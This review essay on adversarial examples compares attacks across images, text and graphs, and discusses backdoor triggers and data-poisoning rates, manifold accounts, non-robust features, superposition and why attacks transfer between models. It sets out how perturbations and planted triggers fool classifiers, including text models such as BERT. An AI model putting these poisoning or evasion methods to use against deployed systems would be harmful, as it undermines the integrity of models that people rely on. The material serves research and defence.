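The method uses a different encoder, decoder, combination function and similarity function for each kind of data. For images, it adds the perturbation to the pixels. For text, it shifts each word's embedding and then picks the nearest word in the vocabulary. For graphs, it changes the features of nodes but not the edges.

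The generator fooled an image classifier on 92% of CIFAR-10 training pictures, while PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack reached 100%. On film reviews, with at most 15% of the words changed, it succeeded on 71%, while two earlier gradient attacks reached 32% and 36%. On the citation network Cora, it succeeded on 88% of nodes when it could change their own features, and a version without random codes reached 100%. When it could change only the features of five neighbours, it succeeded on 62%, against 33% for Nettack. On inputs it had not trained on, its success rates were 81% for images, 61% for text and 91% for Cora.

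These results show that the same method can attack images, text and graphs, but not that the perturbations are alike, because Bose and colleagues trained separate generators with different parts and never compared their outputs. The generators are all trained to make a wrong class score higher, which is the aim of every attack. All of one image generator's perturbations lie on a surface with no more dimensions than the code has numbers, because the decoder's only input is the code. But this restriction comes from the generator's design, and PGD did better without it. When a first attempt failed, drawing a new code for the same input often produced a perturbation that worked, so even a single generator doesn't always produce the same pattern for a given input.

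### What backdoor triggers have in common

A backdoor attack plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some of the training data, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested a square of random pixels as the trigger in images, a few fixed words in text, a 7 kHz tone in sound, and either a small subgraph or a set of altered node features in graphs.

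The share of poisoned training examples had the largest effect on attack success in images, text, sound and graphs. Larger triggers also worked better in images, text and sound. In graphs, success peaked with a trigger of five nodes and then fell slightly, and the number of altered node features made no clear difference. The best position for a trigger depended on the network and the dataset. Placing the trigger at the end of a text worked best with one classifier but not with another.

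The amount of poison needed also varied widely. With 300 poisoned pictures among 50,000, the simplest image attack always succeeded. On Cora, an attack that poisoned 20% of the training nodes succeeded only 72% of the time against a graph convolutional network. Koffas and colleagues see enough in common to hope for more general defences, but they describe their findings only as indications.

The attacker creates a backdoor during training, so the attack doesn't need to exploit a weakness the model already has. Almost any distinctive pattern can serve as a trigger, and more examples of it will strengthen the association in most learning systems. The shared findings therefore show how models learn planted patterns, but we can learn little from them about which changes would fool a model trained on clean data.

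No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare successful perturbations across images, text and graphs. The nearest ones cover a narrower range or measure something else. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) attacks six kinds of input, including video, thermal images and audio, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, but reports the loss of accuracy, not the features of the perturbations. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) compares perturbations by eye for systems that recognise the same person in different cameras. The perturbations contained both texture and patterns related to the person on ordinary colour images, but were mostly texture on near-infrared and thermal images.

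*Band Together* (2026) examines attacks that promote an item to many users in a single system that uses both images and text. It finds that the image and text gradients respond to different groups of users and point in conflicting directions. The attack alters the numerical embeddings of the images and text, so the result doesn't directly concern pixels or words. Still, if perturbations differ between types of camera and can conflict inside one model, they are unlikely to look alike across pixels, words and edges.

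### Comparing the candidates

A shared property might instead be something perturbations do, such as transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists work on transfer in face recognition, object detection and text classification. For graphs, *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) reports that one perturbation vector also works on PubMed, a dataset far removed from the others, while random changes have no effect. The attacked model converts every dataset to the same basis, which probably makes this transfer easier. The "domains" in that study are different graph datasets, so it doesn't show transfer from graphs to images or text.

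The table compares five candidates, using this and the evidence from each kind of data.

| Property | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the model's most sensitive directions | Common but not necessary: some PGD perturbations point against the gradient at the original image | By analogy only: greedy attacks pick the swaps that most lower the correct class's score | By analogy only: Nettack picks changes by their effect on a substitute network |
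| Low probability under natural data | Usual but not necessary: attacks tend to leave the data manifold, but some succeed close to it | Not necessary under a simple language model: accuracy still fell to 33.2% when altered reviews stayed about as probable | Unclear: attacks add unusual edges, but so do random additions |
| Concentration in few directions | Partial: random vectors from a space of 100 directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of pictures | No direct test: a word swap has a direction only in the embedding | Partial: *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* finds a vector that works on several datasets |
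| Transfer to other models or data | Frequent: attackers use it when they cannot see the model | Weak in one study: other models kept 78% to 91% accuracy | Present: Nettack relies on it |
| Statistical oddity | Depends on the dataset: mostly high frequencies on CIFAR-10, lower ones on ImageNet | Mostly incidental: lists of synonyms contain many rare words | Clear in homophilous graphs, disputed in heterophilous ones |

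For text and graphs, the evidence that sensitivity is a common property mostly reflects how the attacks search, because an attack that picks the most effective change at each step will produce effective changes. Testing anything further would require a measure of sensitivity that doesn't come from the attack itself.

### The same words for different facts

Some apparent agreement between fields comes from using the same words for different things. "Low-rank" can describe the layout of a single perturbation or a set of perturbations that share a few directions. In work on graphs, a "high-rank" attack mainly affects the small singular values of the adjacency matrix.

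An image perturbation can be both high-frequency and low-rank. For example, a chessboard pattern has the highest frequency an image can hold, because it alternates between light and dark at every pixel. As a matrix, it has rank one, because it is the product of one alternating column and one alternating row. In graphs, however, researchers associate low rank with broad structure, which is closer to what low frequency means in an image.

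"Frequency" causes similar trouble. In text it usually means how often a word occurs, so the typical attack moves towards low frequencies. In a graph, it can mean how much a value $x$ varies between linked nodes, which one can measure by

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in E} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

If each biology paper in the earlier graph of six papers has the value 1 and each physics paper has the value −1, only the edge between C and D contributes to the sum, which is 4. When the attacker links A to F, the sum doubles to 8, so the same values now count as higher-frequency. This attack changes which papers are neighbours and leaves their values fixed, whereas an image attack changes pixel values on a fixed grid.

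### Do perturbations leave the data manifold?

Low probability is a more promising candidate, because it can be defined without reference to pixels, words or edges. In the usual version of this idea, natural data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and successful perturbations move inputs off it. Training constrains a network's behaviour near this surface but does little to constrain it elsewhere.

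Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain why the network's decision boundary would run so close to natural images. Natural images can be pictured as red and blue points, one colour for each of two classes, on a flat sheet in the middle of a room. When the researchers trained small networks on data of this kind, the boundary first moved close to the sheet and settled almost parallel to it, rather than standing upright between the colours as one might expect. It then formed shallow dimples, passing just below the points of one class and just above those of the other.

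Such a boundary is easy to learn, because the dimples can stay shallow if the score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet. It also leaves every point close to the wrong class. An attacker who moves straight up or down from the sheet crosses the boundary without moving towards real images of the other class, which would explain why most perturbations look like noise.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts with known shifts, rotations and other distortions, so they knew the manifold exactly. When PGD altered a letter, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original letter, which means the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. The result was similar for handwritten characters, where they had to estimate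 the manifold from neighbouring examples.

A right angle between a perturbation and the image manifold is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a manifold with far fewer. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and each image has $n$ values, a random vector is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its component along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues measured the same ratio for PGD perturbations, estimating the manifold with a network that compresses images. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the manifold and recorded how much longer the perturbations had to be.

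| Dataset | Image values | Manifold dimensions | Length ratio, random vector | Length ratio, PGD | Length needed on the manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Only on CIFAR-10 were PGD perturbations closer to perpendicular than random vectors, and only slightly. The last two columns agree because, under the linear approximation, both equal $\|w\|/\|Pw\|$, where $w$ is the gradient and $Pw$ is its part along the manifold. An attack confined to the manifold needs a perturbation $\|w\|/\|Pw\|$ times as long as an unrestricted one. The shortest unrestricted perturbation points along $w$, so its length ratio is also $\|w\|/\|Pw\|$.

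If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, adversarial perturbations would have the same ratios as random vectors. The measured ratios are close to those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that a typical direction along the manifold is about as dangerous as one leading off it. On MNIST, a typical direction along the manifold is more dangerous. Attacks may leave the manifold mainly because many more directions lead off it than along it. However, the estimated manifold is crude. On CIFAR-10, the average image is 7.88 away from its own reconstruction, while a successful perturbation is only about 0.3 long.

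### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. They changed the inputs of a program or network that generates images of one class, so that each result would still be a plausible member of that class. By their definition, such an image $\tilde{x}$ counts only if the classifier gets it wrong while the correct class $y$ remains the most probable:

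$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other class } y'.$$

Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold in every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Some had a slightly different slant or thickness, and a handwritten 8 lost its tail. With more training data, attacks on the manifold succeeded less often and the error on normal test images fell with them, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are just the usual mistakes a model makes on new data.

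Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) dispute that such examples are a minor part of the problem in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They approximated the manifold by the directions in which training pictures of a class vary most. On CIFAR-10, an attack limited to the top 500 of these 3,072 directions reduced accuracy to 12%. An attack of the same maximum size in the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%, and unrestricted PGD reduced it to about 5%. Changes along the directions in which pictures vary most were therefore more harmful than changes along those in which they barely vary. The altered pictures may still not have been natural, since 500 directions only loosely approximate the manifold.

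Xiao and colleagues also used image generators to attack networks. They say these attacks succeed more often than ordinary PGD, but for normally trained networks this was true only on CIFAR-10, where the generator attack reduced accuracy to 3.4% and PGD reduced it to 5.4%. On MNIST, PGD was clearly stronger. The generators could also change the picture by more than the usual budget. The difference was clearest after adversarial training with PGD, when the CIFAR-10 network had 50.2% accuracy against PGD but only 8.5% against the generator attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) likewise connects vulnerability to how poorly the classes separate along the manifold.

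### The network's own idea of a class

A newer account concerns the inputs that a network accepts as members of a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started with images of random noise and adjusted each until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then counted the dimensions over which the results spread, using

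$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along perpendicular directions. If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest, $d$ is $k$. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. If the inputs that a network calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog will have one nearby. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer dimensions, although even these had far more than natural images.

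The count depends partly on where the search starts. Random noise already spreads over every dimension, so if a short step is enough to fool the network, the results will keep nearly all of that spread. A low count may therefore mean that the network is hard to fool from noise, which would make the link between low counts and robustness less surprising.

Salvatore and colleagues also calculate distances for a simple model in which the class is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072, the squared distance from a random point to the class falls from about 500 to about 50. The distance itself is then about 7, while a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. High dimension brings the class closer in this model, but not close enough to explain a typical attack.

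All of these tests used images. For text, the main evidence is that altered sentences are fragile, but their closeness to the decision boundary may also explain this. For graphs, a manifold is harder to estimate because a dataset like Cora is a single graph, not a collection of similar ones. One would have to compare the neighbourhoods of individual nodes instead.

### What follows from the definition

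A weak form of the claim about low probability holds for images, text and graphs alike. If a model is accurate, adversarial examples as a group are improbable, whatever method the attacker used, because a successful perturbation always makes the model err. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of natural inputs. Any adversarial example that could occur naturally must be among the other 5%, and all other adversarial examples lie outside the natural data.

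A detector cannot do much with this, because it would have to identify which inputs the model gets wrong. Those inputs can be improbable as a group even though some of them look as natural as their correctly classified neighbours. For example, replacing "film" with "films" changed BERT's rating of a review, but the new word did not stand out. A detector depends on the stronger claim that each adversarial example is visibly less natural than a normal input. The attacks along the manifold and the probability-preserving changes to reviews are both evidence against that claim.

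The other properties in the table are empirical, and their strength depends on the attack, the data and the model. Transfer, in which a change that fools one model also fools another, occurs in images, text and graphs, although the evidence for text is weak. The definition doesn't require transfer.

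## Why do attacks on separately trained models find similar perturbations?

Two networks that start from different random weights, and perhaps differ in design, often make the same mistake on the same perturbed input. Some researchers look for the cause in the data, which may contain fragile patterns that every accurate model learns to use. Others look at how networks store what they learn, because a network that packs many features into few dimensions lets them interfere with one another. Both explanations could be true, but they differ on when a perturbation should fail to transfer between networks and on what a defender should change.

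### How much do two models share?

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular perturbations of one image could fool a model, and how many of those also fooled a second model. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation that uses the whole budget succeeds if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least some value $\alpha$. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular ones can't add up to more than 1, so in $d$ dimensions the largest possible number of successful perpendicular perturbations is

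$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right).$$

In the first experiment, attacks on a simple network trained on MNIST digits, with perturbations limited to length 5, found an average of about 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled it. About 25 of these also fooled a deeper network. Random perturbations from the space they spanned fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, about 15 perpendicular perturbations fooled the first, and an average of only 2.24 of these also fooled the second.

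These counts depend heavily on the budget. A perturbation of length 0.90 can fool the cat-and-dog classifier, so a budget of length 5 would allow 30 perpendicular perturbations that fool it, even though its score changes along only one direction. The figure of 25 therefore mostly reflects how much the budget exceeds the distance to the decision boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues also found more direct evidence by measuring the distance between the boundaries of different models. They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine (another simple classifier) and a neural network, on digits and on a malware dataset. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input, whether measured in an adversarial direction, a random direction or the direction of the nearest input from another class. A perturbation that goes slightly past one boundary will therefore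 usually cross the other. These measurements don't explain why the models are so similar.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give an explanation based on the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the class on average:

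$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the budget $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the class. Ordinary training optimises a model only to predict the class, so it does not favour robust features.

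Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, that each follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose there are two independent measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are equally informative, so the best classifier multiplies the second by 10 to compensate for its smaller scale, which gives the score $x_1 + 10x_2$. A typical member of the first class scores 2. An attacker can make this score negative by lowering the second measurement by just over 0.2, whereas changing only the first would require lowering it by more than 2.

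Better training on the same data would not fix this classifier's vulnerability, because any model that learns the task well will use the second measurement. A perturbation that fools one such model will therefore fool the others, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues used a standard network to perturb every CIFAR-10 training picture towards a chosen class. They limited each perturbation to a length of 0.5, which left the pictures looking nearly unchanged. They then trained a new network on these pictures, with the chosen classes as labels. Park and colleagues later applied the same method to universal perturbations.

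When the chosen classes were random, the new network classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. On nine broad classes from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. About one CIFAR-10 training picture in ten kept its correct label by chance, but overall the labels were unrelated to the visible objects, so the network must have learned something about the true classes from the perturbations.

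The model may have learned from faint robust features, though. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) points out that a small perturbation towards "cat" can make a picture slightly more cat-like in ways a robust model would also use. Because the labels are random, nothing else in the picture predicts them, so even a slight trace is informative. Goh trained a linear classifier on these pictures using only ten robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%.

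A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by always shifting each class to the same wrong one. For example, every bird is perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". The visible bird then predicts the label perfectly during training, but a network that relies on it will call real birds cats. The new network still correctly classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures and 64.4% of those from the ImageNet classes. Goh's robust features gave only 6.81% accuracy in this version, which is worse than guessing. Goh accepts that non-robust features probably explain most of the result.

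Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically, then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. As a control, they did the same with a standard network. They then trained new networks on the adjusted pictures with standard training and tested them on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set.

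| Training pictures | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, perturbations up to 0.25 | Accuracy, perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Normal | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt using a standard network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt using a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

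The third and fourth rows differ only in the training images, so the training data must account for part of the vulnerability. Rebuilding the images requires a robust network, and the network trained on them is less robust than that one, so this doesn't give defenders a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation.

There is less evidence about transfer itself. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures perturbed for a ResNet-50, using the shifted labels. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also more susceptible to perturbations transferred from the ResNet-50. This result is expected if transfer depends on shared features, but five designs are a small sample.

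### Attacks that use no shared features

A perturbation can also succeed without containing anything another network could learn. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network $f$ but not ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same task. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

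where $y$ is the correct class and $y_{\text{targ}}$ the attacker's target. The first term pushes $f$ towards the target, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct answer.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD reached its target 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its perturbations also worked on a newly trained network. Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its perturbations transferred. The new network was not one of the ten used to construct those perturbations, so the attack had avoided what such networks generally share.

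Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the PGD perturbations classified 23.7% of normal pictures correctly, but one trained on the new perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly. The second network had learned to use the visible objects instead, and gave the shifted label for 75.9% of the test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that the result strengthens the link between transfer and such features, because both disappeared together.

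A network can be vulnerable even when the data seem to have no fragile pattern. In another of Nakkiran's experiments, a network was trained to distinguish nearly white images from nearly black ones, with 10% of the training examples mislabelled. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the examples, including the mislabelled ones, changed its classification of almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it attributes to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

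Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same values on all natural data but different values on inputs just off that data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the definition, whether or not any model learns them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* that perhaps only certain network designs can learn the features that cause adversarial examples. The explanation for transfer therefore depends on networks tending to learn similar features, as well as on their having similar data.

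*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as ordinary ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Learning to classify correctly is a weaker test, because a pattern may help with one set of classes and little else.

### Fragments of familiar objects

A useful pattern may be fragile and still be recognisable to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These parts predict the class well, but they cover so few pixels that an attacker can imitate or disturb them with a small change.

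Separately trained networks could have mid-level features of this kind in common, because detecting noses, whiskers and patches of fur is useful to all of them, even if they combine these fragments in different ways. This would also fit the masking and generation that Menn and colleagues saw when they averaged perturbations over many networks. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the results of the wrong-label experiments don't depend on it. If it is correct, a defender can't remove the fragile features without also weakening recognition of the object they belong to.

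### Features that share dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. It assigns each feature a direction in a hidden layer, but there isn't room for all the directions to be perpendicular. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit the resulting overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length one, the hidden layer contains $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

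$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

Interference is the sum of the effects that overlapping features have on each other. It is usually small because a natural input activates only a few features, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together.

Stevinson and colleagues study this in a small linear network. Each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. This lets them recompute the correct answer after every perturbation and count an attack only if that answer hasn't changed. The network compresses the input to $m$ hidden numbers with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores class $c$ as $w_c^\top h$. The perturbation of a given length that most raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ is proportional to

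$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

If the class directions are perpendicular, this perturbation changes only the evidence for $j$ and $k$. Otherwise, it also changes the evidence for other classes.

An arrangement of three classes that they describe shows how this causes an error. In two dimensions, class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 has (1, −1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose an input has 0.5 units of evidence for class 2 and none for the others, so the network correctly classifies it as class 2. An attacker then adds 0.4 units of evidence for class 3. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are now about 0.28, 0.22 and 0.05, so the network classifies the input as class 1, even though it contains no evidence for that class. A second network has the same directions for classes 1 and 2, but its direction for class 3 is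 (1, 1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$. After the same change, class 2 still has the highest score, with 0.78 against 0.75 for class 3 and 0.28 for class 1. The perturbation doesn't transfer, although both networks have the same number of dimensions.

PGD found perturbations close to those the formula predicts. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random directions. This match is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because in a linear network the formula gives the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree whatever the cause. Superposition does explain why the gradient involves evidence for unrelated classes.

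The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone can't explain this, because a network with five dimensions and 20 classes still had 33.5% robust accuracy.

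### From shared data to shared geometry

Superposition explains why attacks transfer if separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues expected correlations in the data to limit the possible arrangements, because features that often occur together should take up directions that interfere less. They trained networks on three kinds of synthetic data and, for each kind, tested attacks between 45 pairs of networks.

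With independent features, the arrangement varied widely between networks, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. In the third dataset, the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to be active together. Networks trained on it arranged their classes in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. In this setting, the data affect transfer through the arrangement of features, and training on the same task isn't enough to make most attacks transfer.

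Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same structure in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores. They then compared each attack's push towards every class in pixel space with the push predicted from the overlap between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because the attack's aim already determines how those change. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions in the inserted layer and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 and 0.34 with 100.

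Some of the drop on CIFAR-10 may come from the number of dimensions alone. An attack has to move the hidden representation towards the target's side of the boundary. A random move to that side would have an average cosine of 0.64 with the predicted direction in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. The 0.89 measured in two dimensions is clearly above 0.64, so the attacks do follow the geometry of a very narrow layer, but the result for ten dimensions provides little support for the same claim about a wider one.

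A more serious difficulty is that the wider layers didn't make the networks more robust. Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under a 2/255 attack only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy without an attack was also much higher with ten dimensions, so the attack overturned about 80% of correct answers in the narrowest network and 85% in the widest. Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly flat accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The result also suggests that overlap between the final class directions is not the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, although features may interfere in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and may be secondary in some models.

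### Does changing one change the other?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks stored more features in superposition when the features were rarer. As superposition increased, perturbations did more damage, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

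A further experiment tested whether making networks more robust also reduces superposition. It used adversarial training, with half of the training loss coming from perturbed inputs. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the one pair examined closely, features interfered about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Some of the trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

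Researchers have no way to change superposition directly in real networks, so they can only vary robustness and see whether superposition changes with it. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks that had undergone different strengths of adversarial training on ImageNet. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also make a network's activity simpler and easier to compress, whether or not its features overlap.

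Pictures perturbed by PGD also activated more dictionary features than normal pictures did, with an average of 351 rather than 126 in the last group of layers. We would expect this if attacks combine many overlapping features. However, the dictionary was built to describe activity on ordinary pictures, so it might need more features to describe any unusual input. Testing random perturbations of the same size would help to separate these explanations.

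### When do attacks fail to transfer?

Two accurate models can both be easy to fool without being fooled by the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples don't transfer between linear and quadratic models. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, moving an input along the difference between the class averages fools both kinds of model. Whether attacks transfer therefore depends on the data as well as the models.

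Attacks can fail to transfer when two models rely on different measurements. Suppose one measurement is slightly positive in class A and slightly negative in class B. A second is either strongly positive or strongly negative in class A, and close to zero in class B. A linear model can use only the first, because the second has no consistent sign. A quadratic model can square the second and rely mostly on that. Attacks on the two models will then change different measurements.

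Transfer also depends on where the attacker makes the change. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compare two networks that give identical outputs but use different internal representations. The first computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ hidden numbers. The second transforms those numbers with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts the weights to compensate:

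$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w.$$

If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, the second network computes

$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x+\delta) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta).$$

The harm is the same in both networks. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ to the hidden numbers instead, the second network's output is

$$\tilde w \cdot \big(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta\big) = f(x) + w \cdot Q\delta.$$

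In the first network, the same change would have added $w \cdot \delta$. The best attack of a given length on the first network points along $w$, so if $Q$ is a rotation, the share of the harm that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version.

For a random rotation or reflection, $R$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the attack moves the second network's output the wrong way. The average size of $R$ is approximately $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 0.035 for 512 hidden numbers. Gupta and colleagues describe this as an exponential decline, but the average falls only as one over the square root of $H$, so four times as many dimensions halve it. What becomes exponentially unlikely is strong transfer, since

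$$\Pr\{|R| \ge t\} \le 2\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2\right).$$

With 512 dimensions, the chance that at least half the harm carries over is below one in $10^{27}$.

Superposition is consistent with attacks on separately trained models finding similar perturbations. If two networks differ only by a rotation of all their feature directions together, the angles between those directions are the same, so the features interfere in the same way and both networks respond to inputs in the same way. An input perturbation can therefore transfer between them, even though a hidden direction copied from one network has no meaning in the other.

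Gupta and colleagues also tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting point. They optimised universal perturbations on 20 CIFAR-10 pictures from one class, using between one and seven of the networks. Perturbations to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the remaining networks. Perturbations to hidden layers were much less successful on those networks, though attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred a little. The maximum change per value ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixels were on a scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest allowed the whole picture to be replaced. The pixel results are therefore weak evidence that faint perturbations transfer, and other studies provide better evidence. With language models, they again found that changes to the input could transfer,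 while changes to internal representations mostly didn't unless the models' representations were closely aligned.

### What should a defender change?

The two explanations lead to different predictions for a network with enough dimensions to store each feature in its own direction. If interference causes the vulnerability, such a network should be much less vulnerable. If non-robust features cause it, the extra dimensions won't help, because those features will still be useful for classification. The classifier with two measurements has no superposition, yet a small change still makes it misclassify. The results for vision transformers with wider final layers fit the non-robust features explanation better, unless most of the interference happens in earlier layers.

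The accounts also differ about networks that learn the same features but arrange them differently. The superposition account predicts that attacks will transfer poorly between such networks, and an experiment by Stevinson and colleagues could be extended to test this. They fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was near 100%, and the arrangement of the classes varied randomly between runs. If attacks transferred as well between these networks as between ones trained only on CIFAR-10, the arrangement of classes in the final layer could not be the main factor in transfer.

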